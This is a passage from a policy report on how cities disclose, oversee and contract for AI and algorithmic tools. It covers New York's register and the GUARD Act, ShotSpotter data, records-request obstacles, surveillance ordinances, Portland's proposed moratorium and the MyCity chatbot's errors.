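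A report of zero tools can also mislead. The city's housing department reported none, although it built a model that scores buildings by the risk that landlords will harass tenants. The Department of Social Services uses the scores to decide where to knock on doors, so the model is listed under that department. The housing department may have followed the rules, since the law covers the tools an agency uses, not those it builds. But a tenant who checked only the housing department's entry would miss the model.

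Sixty of the 86 tools involve a vendor or another outside organization. In more than half of those entries, the agency states that the data behind the product is proprietary. Three entries withhold the vendor's name. Two of these are for facial recognition tools, at the fire department and the Department of Investigation, and both agencies cite confidentiality agreements. The police department names the vendor of its facial recognition software, DataWorks, so it is hard to see what the other two agencies protect by withholding theirs.

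### What the ShotSpotter entry leaves out

According to the register's page on ShotSpotter, the police have used the gunshot detection system since March 2015 to help them respond to gunfire. The page also outlines how a sound becomes an alert. The vendor maintains the software, and its training data is proprietary.

The entry does not list the cost, contract terms, error rate or test results, and the law does not require any of these. The police entered "Not specified" for frequency of use. They listed the affected population as "Geographic space", although officers go to these places expecting gunfire and may stop people there.

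The most misleading statement is "Notifications are sent for confirmed gunfire". Here "confirmed" can only mean that the company's reviewers judged the sound to be a gunshot, whereas in police records it means that officers found evidence of a shooting. The New York City Comptroller found that, by the police standard, no more than 20 percent of alerts were confirmed in any sampled month. A resident who read only the register could reasonably conclude that the figure was close to 100 percent.

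Public defenders at Brooklyn Defender Services (BDS) used a records request to obtain a police spreadsheet recording the outcome of every alert from March 2015 to August 2024. It covered 75,266 alerts, or almost 22 a day. Officers confirmed 16.57 percent of them and recovered a gun after fewer than 0.9 percent. According to BDS, the police had never told the public that they kept these figures, though the comptroller had used part of the same data in the June 2024 audit.

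BDS opposes the technology and sometimes goes further than the data allow. Its report describes the unconfirmed alerts as "largely false", but the spreadsheet has only two labels, so the unconfirmed category includes both proven false alarms and cases where officers could not tell. BDS also calculated that Black New Yorkers live in precincts with 93 percent more unconfirmed alerts than the city average. Part of this gap exists because the police first put sensors in precincts with many confirmed shootings. The register did not contain the data needed to make or debate this calculation.

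### Registers in four other cities

Amsterdam and Helsinki opened the first well-known city registers together in September 2020. San José and San Francisco followed with different designs.

| City | Coverage | Vendor detail | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Tools that pass the three-part test | Vendor's name and role, with some names withheld | Yearly, by law |
| San José | Approved AI systems that affect the public | The vendor's completed FactSheet, beside the city's own review | Since 2023, as the city approves systems |
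| San Francisco | AI in use, except tools only for internal administration or cybersecurity | Vendors help answer 22 standard questions | Required by ordinance, but still preliminary in February 2026 |
| Amsterdam | Algorithms the city chooses to list, in the Dutch national register | Varies by entry | Voluntary, and old claims can outlast a system |
| Helsinki | AI systems the city chooses to list, at first mostly chatbots and library tools | Varies by entry | Voluntary |

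San José's design gives residents the most information about a vendor's product because the city builds its register from purchase reviews. The city reviews every technology purchase and adds approved AI systems that affect the public to the register. It has kept the register since January 2023, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *San José AI Reviews Inventory* (2024). A register built this way can be no better than the vendor's answers, and many FactSheets contain no test results.

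San Francisco's rules are more demanding on paper. The Board of Supervisors passed an ordinance that created a public inventory with reporting duties and enforcement measures. Entries were to cover each tool's purpose, accuracy, biases and limits, according to Gazetteer SF's *No one really knows how San Francisco’s government is using AI*. The city had planned a full version by January, but the February 2026 listing for its *San Francisco AI Use Inventory (Chapter 22J)* still described the inventory as an initial release that might be incomplete.

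A separate San Francisco list may be more useful to people who want to influence a purchase. The San Francisco Committee on Information Technology's *Biannual Surveillance Technology Inventory Report* (2025) covers surveillance technology that departments plan to buy as well as what they already use, so residents can object before the city signs a contract. New York's register covers tools after the city has started using them. The city began using Fusus, software from Axon that detects people and vehicles in live camera footage, in January 2025, but the report that covers it came out 14 months later, in March 2026.

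There is little evidence about how many residents use any of these registers. The best evidence comes from New York City, where the Office of Technology & Innovation held four public sessions in Queens libraries in the summer of 2025, with 10 to 30 people at each. In response, the office improved its register by asking agencies for more detail on data and vendors, and by adding questions about how often staff use each tool and how independently it acts. Journalists and researchers probably read these lists more than residents do, and can pass on what they find.

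### Why records requests fail

State records laws let anyone ask a city for its documents. The city searches its files, removes what the law protects, and releases the rest. If a document came from a vendor, the city often warns the vendor, which may claim that parts of it are trade secrets. An official who is unsure has an incentive to side with the vendor, because a company may sue if its secrets are released, while most people who are refused a document give up. If the city withholds the material, the requester has to appeal or go to court, usually without having seen it.

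The legal test for withholding business information differs between governments. New York's law protects it if disclosure "would cause substantial injury to the competitive position" of the company. A resident seeking a chatbot's error records can argue that a competitor would gain little from learning how often it gave tenants a wrong deadline. Federal law makes withholding easier. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a newspaper requested records of how much each store received from the food stamp program. The Supreme Court ruled that the government may withhold business information that the owner keeps private and that officials have promised to protect, even if disclosure would do no substantial harm. The ruling interprets the federal statute and does not bind cities, but state courts sometimes look to federal cases.

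In *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), law professors Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman tested how much the public could learn about six widely used prediction programs, including some from nonprofits and universities. They sent 42 records requests to agencies in 23 states. In almost every case, the replies were not enough to show what policy choices the programs contained or whether they were fair and useful. According to Kuehnert and colleagues' summary of the study, the agencies themselves consistently lacked basic information, such as what data had trained a program or which facts about a person it used.

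Brauneis and Goodman found that companies made overbroad trade-secret claims, but the bigger obstacle was that agencies often had never created or received the records. Their study covered only a few programs and predates the FactSheet and most city registers, so it cannot show how often requests succeed today. It does help explain why the BDS request worked. The police had made the spreadsheet themselves, so the vendor had little basis for calling it a trade secret, and the police could not claim not to have it.

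According to the New York City Comptroller's 2024 audit, the same police department said that the company behind ShotSpotter does not tell it the exact locations of the sensors, so the department could not release them. A city that accepts such an arrangement gives up its own access to the information as well as the public's access under its records law.

### Contract wording that keeps records open

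Two California appeals court cases show that a city's duty to disclose records held by a vendor can depend on what the contract gives the city. In *Community Youth Athletic Center v. City of National City* (2013), a consultant surveyed a neighborhood for the city and kept the field data. The contract made the city the owner of that material, so the court held that the city should have tried to get it when someone requested it. In *Anderson-Barker v. Superior Court* (2019), Los Angeles could look up data about impounded cars in databases that private companies ran. The court held that this access did not give the city possession or control of the data, so the city did not have to produce them. Many software subscriptions are similar, since staff can log in and see results but the vendor controls the records.

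Wording like this would prevent most of these failures (the example is invented):

> The city owns all test results, logs and reports produced under this contract. The vendor will deliver them within 10 days of a request. When it delivers a document, the vendor will mark any passage it considers a trade secret and explain in writing how disclosure would help a competitor. The city may treat unmarked passages as public. The vendor agrees that these items are not trade secrets: its name, its model supplier's name, the system's purpose, the kinds of data it uses, test results, error rates, prices, audit conclusions and incident reports. If someone requests a marked passage, the city will tell the vendor, which then has 10 days to seek a court order blocking its release, at the vendor's expense.

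Ownership of the records solves the problem in the Los Angeles case. The marking rule stops a vendor from stamping "confidential" on every page and requires it to give its reasons before anyone requests the document. The list of items matters most under a test like the federal one, because a vendor that has agreed to disclose its error rates cannot easily claim that the city promised to keep them private. The last sentence shifts the cost of a lawsuit from the resident to the company that wants secrecy.

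A contract clause cannot override public records law. Even if the city owns a chatbot's logs under the contract, it must still protect private information in tenants' conversations. A confidentiality agreement cannot make a public document secret, though an official who has signed one may be slower to release the document. A city should therefore strike out terms that bar it from naming the vendor or require the vendor's approval before it answers a records request.

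State legislatures can require every city to disclose contract terms. In 2015 the Texas Supreme Court let Boeing withhold details of its lease with a public port authority because disclosing them could help competitors. The legislature responded in 2019 with a law that generally requires public bodies to release key contract terms, including the total price and the remedies for breach, and information on whether the vendor performed.

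### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

Rotterdam's welfare fraud model shows what outsiders can learn when they have the system itself. In 2017 the city began using the model, built by the consulting firm Accenture, to decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The model was trained on past investigations and gave each person a risk score. City staff took over its development in 2018, and the city stopped using it in 2021 after outside reviewers criticized it.

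Reporters from Lighthouse Reports and the magazine *WIRED* obtained the model and its training data after long negotiations under the Dutch freedom of information law, and published their findings in March 2023. The model used 315 pieces of information about each person. Some were subjective, such as a caseworker's opinion of the person's ability to influence others, and some were intrusive, such as the length of the person's last relationship. The reporters ran the model and found that it gave higher scores to women, parents and people who spoke little Dutch. It was also hardly better than random selection at finding people who had broken the rules.

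A register entry could have disclosed some of this. A list of the inputs would have shown that the city counted language skills, which Rotterdam's audit office had warned in 2021 could produce biased results. But a list doesn't show how much a factor matters or how it combines with others. For example, struggling with Dutch might add little to one person's score but a lot to a single mother's. Measuring that requires access to the model, or someone who will run tests on it.

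The training data covered people the city had already investigated, so it was not a fair sample of everyone on welfare. The reporters' findings about how the model scored those people are therefore more reliable than any estimate from the data of how many people of each kind it wrongly sent to investigators.

Rotterdam could hand over the model partly because it had taken the work in-house. Houston's school district could not have handed over the model behind its teacher scores, because SAS would not show the calculations even to the district. A city that rents its software can still get some outside scrutiny by reserving the right to let independent researchers test the system without the vendor releasing a copy of the model.

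### Do registers explain anything?

Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen argue in *Dutch Comfort* (2021) that registers like Amsterdam's and Helsinki's can become "ethics theater". They say a list of harmless chatbots makes AI in government look normal and well managed, and draws attention away from whether a city should use certain systems at all. They were responding to the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who had praised the two registers as a model for other cities.

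Some entries support the criticism. New York's page on its MyCity chatbot notes that the city shut it down in February 2026 but gives no reason. Several entries refer readers to the vendor's website for more information. Amsterdam's entry on Smart Check still describes the abandoned welfare model as fairer than the process it was meant to replace.

A public register is useful even when it explains little, because people can only request records about systems they know exist. Council members in New Orleans could not ask about Palantir's predictive software while they did not know the police had it. A reliable register would have listed it. Registers serve this purpose only if they are complete, so a missing entry is a worse fault than a vague one.

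Cities could answer much of the criticism by linking each register entry to the contract, the latest test results and any audit. New York already has these documents for ShotSpotter, so linking them would take little work. Someone also needs to correct the register when the facts change, and nobody has that duty if the register is voluntary.

### Does disclosure help people evade detection?

Agencies often refuse to disclose details because people could use them to avoid getting caught. Local Law 35 allows this when disclosure would endanger public safety or interfere with an active investigation. It has no express exemption for proprietary information, unlike the New York City Council's 2018 law creating a task force on automated decisions.

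Agencies have good reason to withhold some details. New York's Department of Environmental Protection withholds the name of its cybersecurity vendor because an attacker who knew the product could look for its known flaws. A welfare office would be unwise to publish the exact size of a bank deposit that triggers an investigation, because recipients who wanted to hide income could keep their deposits just below it.

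The argument that secrecy prevents evasion is much weaker when people cannot change the factor a system uses, or can change it only by behaving honestly. A welfare recipient in Rotterdam could not become younger or stop being a parent to lower a score. Nobody can evade a gunshot detector by learning that police confirmed 16.57 percent of its alerts. Agencies that cite evasion should therefore have to show how disclosing a particular fact would help a wrongdoer, just as vendors that claim trade secrets should have to show how disclosure would help a competitor. A welfare office can keep its deposit threshold secret and still publish how many investigations the software started and how many found nothing wrong.

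## Laws and oversight bodies for city algorithms

Residents can learn from a register that a system exists, but a register does not give anyone the power to refuse one. Several US cities have tried to create that power through laws that set up offices to examine algorithms or require a council vote before the police acquire surveillance tools. Portland, Oregon, is considering a one-year pause on new AI. Most of these laws bind the city, not its vendors, so they affect vendors mainly by changing what the city may buy.

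### New York's task force without a list

New York City's attempts to oversee its algorithms span eight years and three mayors. In 2017, council member James Vacca proposed that agencies publish the source code of algorithms they used to make decisions about people. The council settled for a task force that would study automated decision systems and advise the city on how to oversee them.

The task force, which Mayor Bill de Blasio launched in 2018, took almost a year to hold a public meeting and 18 months to publish a report, according to Route Fifty's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI*. Some of its members, who included academics, advocates and city officials, complained publicly that the city would not tell them which systems it used. The law that created the task force exempted proprietary information and left the city free to ignore the recommendations. In Bovens's terms,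 the task force was a forum that could not get answers or impose consequences.

Critics responded in December 2019 with a "shadow report", *Confronting Black Boxes*, which the lawyer Rashida Richardson edited for the AI Now Institute. It blamed the official effort's failure largely on missing information, disputes over what counted as an automated decision system, and too little public involvement. State auditors were still finding incomplete information and disagreement over definitions in 2026.

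### An officer, an office and a state audit

De Blasio followed one of the task force's suggestions and created the post of algorithms management and policy officer by executive order. His technology office also published *The New York City Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2021). The next mayor, Eric Adams, set up the Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI) in January 2022, gave it responsibility for AI oversight and cut the officer's post. He could do this without the council's approval because the post existed only by executive order. The annual reports continued because the council had required them by law in Local Law 35.

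The State Comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, then audited the city's oversight of AI from January 2019 to November 2022. His office is separate from the City Comptroller's, which audited ShotSpotter. His auditors examined the police, the public schools, the child welfare agency and the buildings department, and concluded that the city lacked "an effective AI governance framework", as City & State's *State comptroller* (2023) reported.

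AI can influence a city's decisions even when the city hasn't bought it. The buildings department lets facade inspectors, who are private engineers hired by building owners, use AI to spot defects in addition to any hands-on inspection it requires. It does not make them report whether they used it, according to the local newspaper Forum. If their software regularly missed a certain kind of crack, the department might never learn why the inspections had failed.

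The Adams administration published an AI Action Plan with 37 actions in October 2023. Two years later, the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI) said it had "addressed" 35 of them, though Route Fifty could not establish which it had finished. OTI's *New York City AI Action Plan Annual Progress Report* (2025) gives the city's own account of its progress.

DiNapoli's auditors reached a less favorable conclusion in a follow-up report on August 27, 2026. In 2023 they had recommended that the city adopt a unified framework for AI, identify gaps in its existing policy, and put in place policies to close them. As of April 2026 the city had only partly carried out each recommendation, according to Smart Cities Dive, a trade publication. OTI had not completed requirements for approving AI tools, procedures for ensuring data quality and monitoring accuracy and bias, or a definition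 of acceptable use, and it was still developing its process for assessing risk.

The two scores do not strictly contradict each other, because an office can "address" an action by starting work on it, while the auditors asked whether the rules existed. The auditors also found that much of the system was optional, a weakness that completing more actions would not have fixed. OTI assessed risks on a "consultative or voluntary basis" and relied on agencies to report their own tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). An agency could avoid scrutiny by declining the assessment.

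OTI also had a stake in what it judged, because it buys and runs technology itself, including the MyCity website. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* found that OTI oversaw the MyCity contracts poorly.

Unlike the task force, the state auditor can demand records from the city and does not depend on the mayor for his job. But he can only recommend changes. Three and a half years passed between his two reports, and the main pressure on the city in the meantime was the prospect of another critical audit.

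### The GUARD Act

On November 25, 2025, the council passed a package of three bills, the Guaranteeing Unbiased AI Regulation and Disclosure (GUARD) Act. The vote on the central bill was 48 to 0. The New York City Council described the bills as a replacement for guidance that agencies could ignore:

| Bill | What it does |
|---|---|
| Intro 199 | Creates an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to assess agencies' tools, take public complaints and carry out corrective action |
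| Intro 926 | Requires citywide standards for fairness testing, privacy, transparency and independent evaluation |
| Intro 1024 | Requires the office to publish a list of the AI systems it has assessed before use |

The key step is the pre-deployment assessment, in which the office examines the risks of an agency's intended use of a tool. Once the tool is in use, residents can submit questions or complaints about it, and the office can take corrective action. The office must also summarize its assessments for the mayor and the council, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024). These powers cover most of what DiNapoli's auditors found missing, including a formal way for the public to raise concerns.

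The child welfare agency's tool for deciding which children may be at higher risk of violence uses facts such as neighborhood and family size, which correlate with income. Assessors could check whether the tool leads the agency to send caseworkers to poor families more often than their circumstances justify, and how staff use its results. But Local Law 35 only requires the agency to list and describe the tool.

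A pre-deployment assessment may still come too late, because by then the agency has bought the tool and the city has lost most of its bargaining power. Route Fifty reported that the office would also write rules for how agencies procure AI. Those rules could require the assessment before an agency signs a contract, or require the contract to include a right to cancel if the product fails.

The published list will show only the systems the office has assessed, so a tool that an agency never submitted will not appear. A reader can't tell from the list alone whether an absent tool is harmless, unreported or awaiting assessment. Comparing the list with the Local Law 35 register would help, since a tool that appears only in the register has probably not been assessed.

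Some supporters wanted a stronger law. Darío Maestro of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, an advocacy group, told the council that the bills did not say what the standards should be or set specific audit criteria. John Paul Farmer, who was de Blasio's chief technology officer, asked whether City Hall would give the office a real part in approvals. He also asked whether its reviews would be fast enough for agencies and flexible enough to let them experiment with low-risk tools. Both concerns are reasonable, but they conflict, because detailed criteria make an office harder to ignore but slow down its reviews.

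### An office with a budget and no visible work

The city had to create the office by June 2026. In July, City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* reported that there was no sign of it, although the new budget included $1.4 million for six employees. City Hall later said that the office was moving ahead, but as of early September it had announced nothing more about the office's work or plans. The office appears not to have opened by early December, about six months after the deadline.

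Six people could probably handle the new tools, since agencies reported starting only 28 in 2025. The same staff would also have to write the citywide standards, answer complaints, and look at the older tools and any that agencies have failed to report.

Zohran Mamdani, who became mayor in January 2026, has hired people who favor strong oversight. Richardson, the editor of the shadow report, now advises his administration on technology. Jennifer Gutiérrez, the council member who sponsored two of the three bills, said in July that the city was in a better position than before. Adams abolished the officer's post by executive order. A mayor cannot do that to this office but can leave its jobs unfilled. The council can respond by holding hearings or putting conditions on the next budget.

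### Votes before the police buy

A surveillance ordinance gives the decision to elected officials instead of an office. The American Civil Liberties Union began promoting a model version in 2016, and about two dozen US cities and counties have adopted something like it. The details vary, but the usual process runs like this:

1. The department publishes an impact report on the technology, covering its purpose, cost, data and likely effects, with a draft policy on how staff may use it.
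2. Residents comment. In some cities an advisory board also reviews the proposal and makes a recommendation.
3. The council votes on the technology and the policy.
4. The department reports on its use of the technology, usually every year, and the council can withdraw its approval.

Under the model law, the approval process starts when a department seeks to acquire the technology, even through a grant, loan or donation. Palantir's gift of predictive software to the New Orleans police would therefore have needed a public vote.

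Seattle, Oakland and San Diego each passed its ordinance after officials had pursued surveillance that residents knew little about. Seattle's police had bought drones with a federal grant. Oakland had planned a center to combine camera feeds and other data from across the city, but after protests the council restricted it to the port in 2014. San Diego had bought streetlights in 2016 mainly to save energy, and residents learned years later that the lights contained cameras and that police were using the footage.

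The votes have seldom stopped a large purchase outright. These recent cases are typical of the pattern:

| City and year | Proposal | Advisory body | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, 2023 | Streetlights with cameras and license plate readers | Opposed | Council approved |
| Seattle, 2024 | Police cameras, a center to monitor them in real time, and gunshot detection | Opposed | Mayor dropped gunshot detection, citing cost; council approved the rest |
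| Oakland, 2025 | Flock license plate readers and cameras | Opposed | Council approved, with limits on data sharing |

In each case, a board studied the proposal, advised against it and was overruled. These outcomes support Bovens's caution about citizen panels, but they do not make the boards useless, since a council is entitled to weigh crime and public opinion differently from privacy experts.

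The ordinances have had other effects. When San Diego's council approved camera-equipped streetlights in 2023, it knew what it was buying, unlike in 2016. Oakland used its ordinance to ban face recognition in 2019 and predictive policing soon afterward. Police departments may also decide not to propose products they expect the council to reject. Those decisions never reach a vote, so the record of approvals probably understates the laws' influence.

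Requiring council approval causes delays, mostly over technology that a city already has. Seattle passed its current ordinance in 2017 and was still voting in 2022 on tools that police had used before it passed. San Diego gave itself one year to review existing technology, found that the ordinance covered far more of it than staff could process, and added three years. Councils also tend to approve old tools routinely, because voting no would take away something officers already rely on. A city could reduce the backlog by reviewing the riskiest tools first and letting the council approve minor ones in groups.

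A sound vote also depends on good information, as Berkeley's purchase of Flock's plate readers showed. Departments describe their surveillance under the ordinances but may not notice that it uses AI. Young, Katell and Krafft (2019), in *Municipal Surveillance Regulation and Algorithmic Accountability*, studied Seattle's law and found notable cases in which city employees had not identified tools as relying on algorithms or machine learning. An impact report could describe who sees a camera's footage without giving the error rate of the software that searches it. A surveillance ordinance would usually not cover a chatbot that advises tenants or software that ranks benefit applications.

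### What happens when police skip the vote

Boston has required council permission for surveillance technology since 2021, but police repeatedly acquired and used tools without it, according to *Councillors to push for tougher rule on police use of surveillance tech* (Miller, 2026). Councillor Ben Weber filed amendments in September 2026 to prevent this, with the support of all but one of his colleagues.

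The council has more power when the police need its approval for money. Miller's *Councilors, community activists grill police, city on surveillance technology* (2026) reported that in November 2026 police officials urged the council to accept a $13 million federal grant, part of which would pay for surveillance technology in Boston and neighboring communities. Councillors can demand a list of products before they vote on a grant. A rule without a penalty gives them no similar leverage, because the police already have the tool by the time the council learns of a violation. An ordinance could fix this by barring payment for any unapproved technology and letting residents ask a court to order the police to stop using it.

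A city council and mayor can also disagree over regulation. In New Bedford, Massachusetts, the council voted in September 2026 to keep the city's Flock cameras switched off temporarily. One councilor, Shane Burgo, said he wanted "tangible" regulation, not a permanent ban (Lennon, 2026, *City Council passes temporary ordinance continuing Flock shutdown*). The mayor, Jon Mitchell, vetoed the measure and then proposed his own ordinance. He said it could be "the national model", but an ACLU lawyer disagreed (Bianchi, 2026, *Mitchell puts forth his own license plate reader ordinance*). After residents complained about plate readers in Quincy, also in Massachusetts, the city approved an ordinance in November that gives councilors more oversight of surveillance technology (Boston 25 News, 2026, *Quincy approves new rules for surveillance cameras, license plate readers*).

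Councils have had reason to act on license plate readers partly because residents can see them on poles. Scoring software used inside an office draws fewer complaints, though it may do more harm to the people it scores.

### Pittsburgh's outside advisers

Pittsburgh's task force on public algorithms began outside government, when an institute at the University of Pittsburgh convened it in 2020. Its members studied how the city and Allegheny County used algorithms, including the county's tool for screening reports of child abuse and a police program meant to predict where crime would occur, which the city had already suspended.

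The task force reported in March 2022. It advised governments to involve the public more when a system carried more risk, seek outside reviews of the riskiest systems, make algorithm reviews part of procurement, and avoid face recognition. Cities such as San José have since adopted much the same approach to risk. But the task force could not require Pittsburgh to respond to its recommendations or follow them, and no city ordinance appears to have turned them into law.

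The city's firmest rule on algorithms predates the report. In September 2020 the council required the police to get its approval before acquiring face recognition or predictive policing software. The ordinance exempts databases that other law enforcement agencies share, so the council's vote on purchases does not stop officers from requesting matches from a state system, as Detroit's police did in Robert Williams's case.

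New York's first task force had official status but failed because it could not get the facts it needed. Pittsburgh's was free to criticize, but the governments it advised had not promised to act on its recommendations, and it failed as a result. A city that sets up a similar body could avoid both problems by giving it a list of systems at the start and committing to answer each recommendation in writing by a fixed date.

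### Portland's pause

In November 2026, Portland's council president, Jamie Dunphy, proposed that the city stop acquiring new AI for about a year, to give a new data privacy office time to start work and write AI oversight rules. "This is not us turning our back on the technology broadly," he told OPB (*Portland considers yearlong moratorium on AI software*, 2026).

The proposal would exempt tools that the city considers low risk, such as software that defends its networks or sorts email. Departments could keep AI already part of their work but could not renew pilots without an exemption from the council. One such pilot uses AI to search suspects' files for child sexual abuse material. According to The Portland Focal's *Portland City Council to Weigh Year-Long Moratorium on New AI Tools* (2026), Dunphy said the police could continue it within its present scope but could not extend it to,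 for instance, retail theft. In his published statement, Police Chief Bob Day did not oppose the pause. He said his department was short of staff and wanted to balance innovation with accountability.

The council discussed the ordinance for about 55 minutes on December 2, according to Windowbox's *Portland City Council AM Session transcript, Dec 02, 2026* (2026). The council's records list three other ordinances from that meeting as passed, but not this one, so the moratorium had not become law.

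Portland city spokesperson Alison Perkins told OPB that every new AI tool already goes through a review that becomes stricter as the risk rises. Dunphy doubts that departments apply the review consistently, and there is some evidence for his view. The newspaper Street Roots reported in October that the police planned to use Microsoft's Copilot assistant although the city had forbidden them to.

That example supports enforcement more than a pause. A department that ignores a specific ban may also ignore a general one, and the moratorium would delay useful tools in departments that follow the rules, such as a program the city has been exploring to help people apply for building permits. A pause makes more sense as a response to the missing staff. Portland resolved in 2023 to inventory its surveillance technology and review its effects on privacy, and in 2025 the council created an office to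 oversee such work. Under the city's ordinance, the office's duties include limiting the use of residents' data to develop AI, but it still has no director.

New York's experience suggests that the year could easily run out before the office is ready. The council could instead end the moratorium once certain steps are complete, such as hiring the director and publishing the rules, and set a final deadline in case they never are. It would also need to say whether the moratorium covers AI that a vendor adds to software the city already has.

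### Somerville's bans on particular uses

Councilors in Somerville, Massachusetts, took a narrower approach in a draft ordinance that would ban AI-written police reports and automated housing decisions. *Somerville AI Oversight Ordinance Targets City Hall Use* (Cortez, 2026) described the draft on November 12. The council does not appear to have voted on it.

A ban on a use has an advantage over a pause on buying because it applies however staff got the tool. An officer who pasted notes into a free chatbot would break Somerville's rule, as would a department that bought Axon's report-writing software. The ban's weakness is that the line between writing a report and helping with one is unclear. Few people would object if an officer dictated an account and the software corrected the grammar, but an officer who approves a draft without reading it has let the software write the report. Like San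 José's risk levels, the rule on housing decisions raises the question of how much a person has to do before a decision stops being automated.

### Purchasing terms and regulation of vendors

Some people who want tighter control of AI see government purchasing as the quickest way to get it. Others think purchasing cannot substitute for regulation. They disagree about what a city can compel a company to do and for whose benefit.

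Purchasing can let a city set detailed requirements for an algorithm more quickly than it could by passing a law. The city can write a minimum test score or access to logs into the contract, and it has more legal freedom as a buyer than as a regulator. If many cities use the same terms, vendors may also offer them to other customers.

Critics such as Sanchez-Graells argue that public buyers are poorly placed to act as regulators. Procurement contracts also can't protect people from algorithms the city doesn't buy, such as those a landlord uses to set rents or a shop uses to scan customers' faces.

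Portland has ordinances on both city and private use of face recognition. The City of Portland's *Prohibit the acquisition and use of Face Recognition Technologies* covers the city's own departments. The city's *Prohibit the use of Face Recognition Technologies by Private Entities* bars businesses from using the technology in places open to the public. It also lets people injured by a violation sue for damages, a right that a rule about city purchasing could not create.

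| | Purchasing terms | Regulation of vendors and their customers |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Companies that choose to sell to the city | Everyone the law covers, including landlords, employers and shops |
| What the city can require | Test results on its own cases, logs, audits, a pass mark | Whatever the law specifies, such as a yearly audit, a notice or a ban |
| Who can enforce it | Usually the city alone | A city agency, and residents if the law lets them sue |
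| Penalty | Withheld payment, repairs, refunds, termination | Fines, damages, court orders |
| How a company can avoid it | Decline the sale, or reach staff through a free tool | Challenge the law, or argue that it does not apply |
| Main obstacle | Weak bargaining power and staff shortages | Lawsuits, state or federal override, and the cost of enforcement |

Cities are more likely to be sued for regulating a vendor than for declining to buy its product. Portland decided to ban the use and sale of algorithms that set rents, after lawsuits elsewhere accused RealPage, a maker of such software, of helping landlords coordinate prices. The council first halted its vote because RealPage had sued Berkeley over a similar ban, the Portland Mercury reported. RealPage argued that Berkeley's ban violated its right to free speech. Portland's ordinance still regulates sellers directly, and it protects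 tenants who have never dealt with the city government.

A law also needs someone to enforce it. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit each year, publish a summary and notify candidates. *Artificially Inevitable* (2026), a report from the New York City Public Advocate, the city's elected ombudsman, calls the law the first of its kind in the country and an example of cities acting without national legislation. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), students checked the websites of 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted an audit. Some of the others may not have used a covered tool, but outsiders cannot tell which employers are breaking the law because it lets employers decide for themselves whether their tools qualify.

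A shortage of city staff to check compliance weakens purchasing terms as well as laws, so it is not a reason to prefer one approach. A vendor can ignore its contract duties until the city complains, but a law like Portland's ban on face recognition by private entities lets a customer go to court without waiting for the city.

Contract terms suit questions that only one buyer can answer, such as whether a chatbot gives correct answers about a particular city's rent rules. Regulation is better for duties that should not depend on a city's bargaining skill. A law requiring vendors to publish their test results and name their model suppliers would give a town of 20,000 people the information that San José has to negotiate for. A single city may lack the legal power to impose such a law on every vendor, and a federal law overriding local AI rules would threaten a city's law more directly than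 its contracts. States are better placed to pass one, leaving cities to negotiate the terms that depend on local conditions.

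## Monitoring, renewing and ending contracts

Audit rights and pass marks protect a city only if someone at the city uses them. That work starts after the contract is signed, when purchasing staff have moved on to the next purchase and the department mainly wants to use the system it bought.

### Work after the signature

The city should name a contract manager, one employee who answers for checking the vendor's work. The manager does not need to understand machine learning, but does need time for the job and the authority to hold back an invoice. For the housing department's $90,000 chatbot, the work might look like this:

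| Task | When | What the city keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the invoice with the list of deliverables | Before each payment | A signed acceptance or refusal of each item |
| Log errors that staff and tenants report | As they come in | The question, the wrong answer, the right one, the model version and the date of the repair |
| Grade a random sample of answers | Monthly | The number graded and the number wrong, by language |
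| Repeat the acceptance test | After a model change and before renewal | Results on the original measure |
| Decide whether to renew | Before the notice deadline | Written reasons |

The check before payment is the easiest to enforce, because a manager can refuse an invoice with one email, while recovering money already paid may take a lawsuit. Software plans often change, and if the city no longer needs a promised item, the manager should sign an amendment that removes it and adjusts the price. Otherwise nobody can later tell whether the city gave up the item or the vendor failed to deliver it.

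An error log cannot show how often a system is wrong, because people report only the errors they notice. A tenant who receives the wrong deadline usually believes it. The monthly sample provides an estimate of the error rate. Suppose a caseworker grades 100 randomly chosen answers a month, which takes less than two days, and the department investigates whenever four or more are wrong. A chatbot with a true error rate of 1 percent would set off an investigation in only about 2 percent of months. If a model update raised the rate to 5 percent, the chance of an investigation would be 74 percent in the first month and 93 percent within two months.

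Four wrong answers in 100 are a reason to run the full acceptance test again, but they do not prove a breach, since a good chatbot will occasionally do this badly in a monthly check. The vendor is in breach if the chatbot then scores below the pass mark in the contract.

### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City ran a public chatbot for more than two years without settling how to measure its accuracy. Mayor Eric Adams announced it in October 2023 as part of MyCity, a website he had promised as a "one-stop shop" for city services. The chatbot ran on Microsoft's Azure AI platform and used more than 2,000 city web pages to answer business owners' questions about local rules. At a panel in March 2024, Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small business, mentioned an Air Canada chatbot that had misinformed a customer about refunds. "That can't happen to government," he said, according to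 THE CITY (2024), a local newsroom.

Later that month The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom that investigates technology, published its own tests of the chatbot. In those tests, the chatbot said that employers could take a share of workers' tips, that shops could refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. All three answers were wrong, though the voucher rule has rare exceptions. Offenhartz (2024) reported in *New York City's AI chatbot* that the chatbot was still giving illegal advice days later. It said that an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment, and that a restaurant could serve cheese a rat had bitten.

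Adams acknowledged that some answers were wrong but kept the chatbot online. "Anyone that knows technology knows this is how it's done," he said. Microsoft said it was working with city employees to improve the answers. The city strengthened the warning on the page to call the chatbot a beta product and tell people not to treat its answers as legal advice. When The Markup asked, the chatbot said it could give professional business advice.

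Adams was right that public use reveals faults that testers miss, but the people finding these faults were business owners who used the chatbot because they did not know the rules. The warning left them to check the answers themselves. A trial also needs an end date or an error rate at which it stops, and this one appears to have had neither. In March 2025 the city expanded the chatbot to cover general city services. Officials later told auditors they had no plans to move it out of beta.

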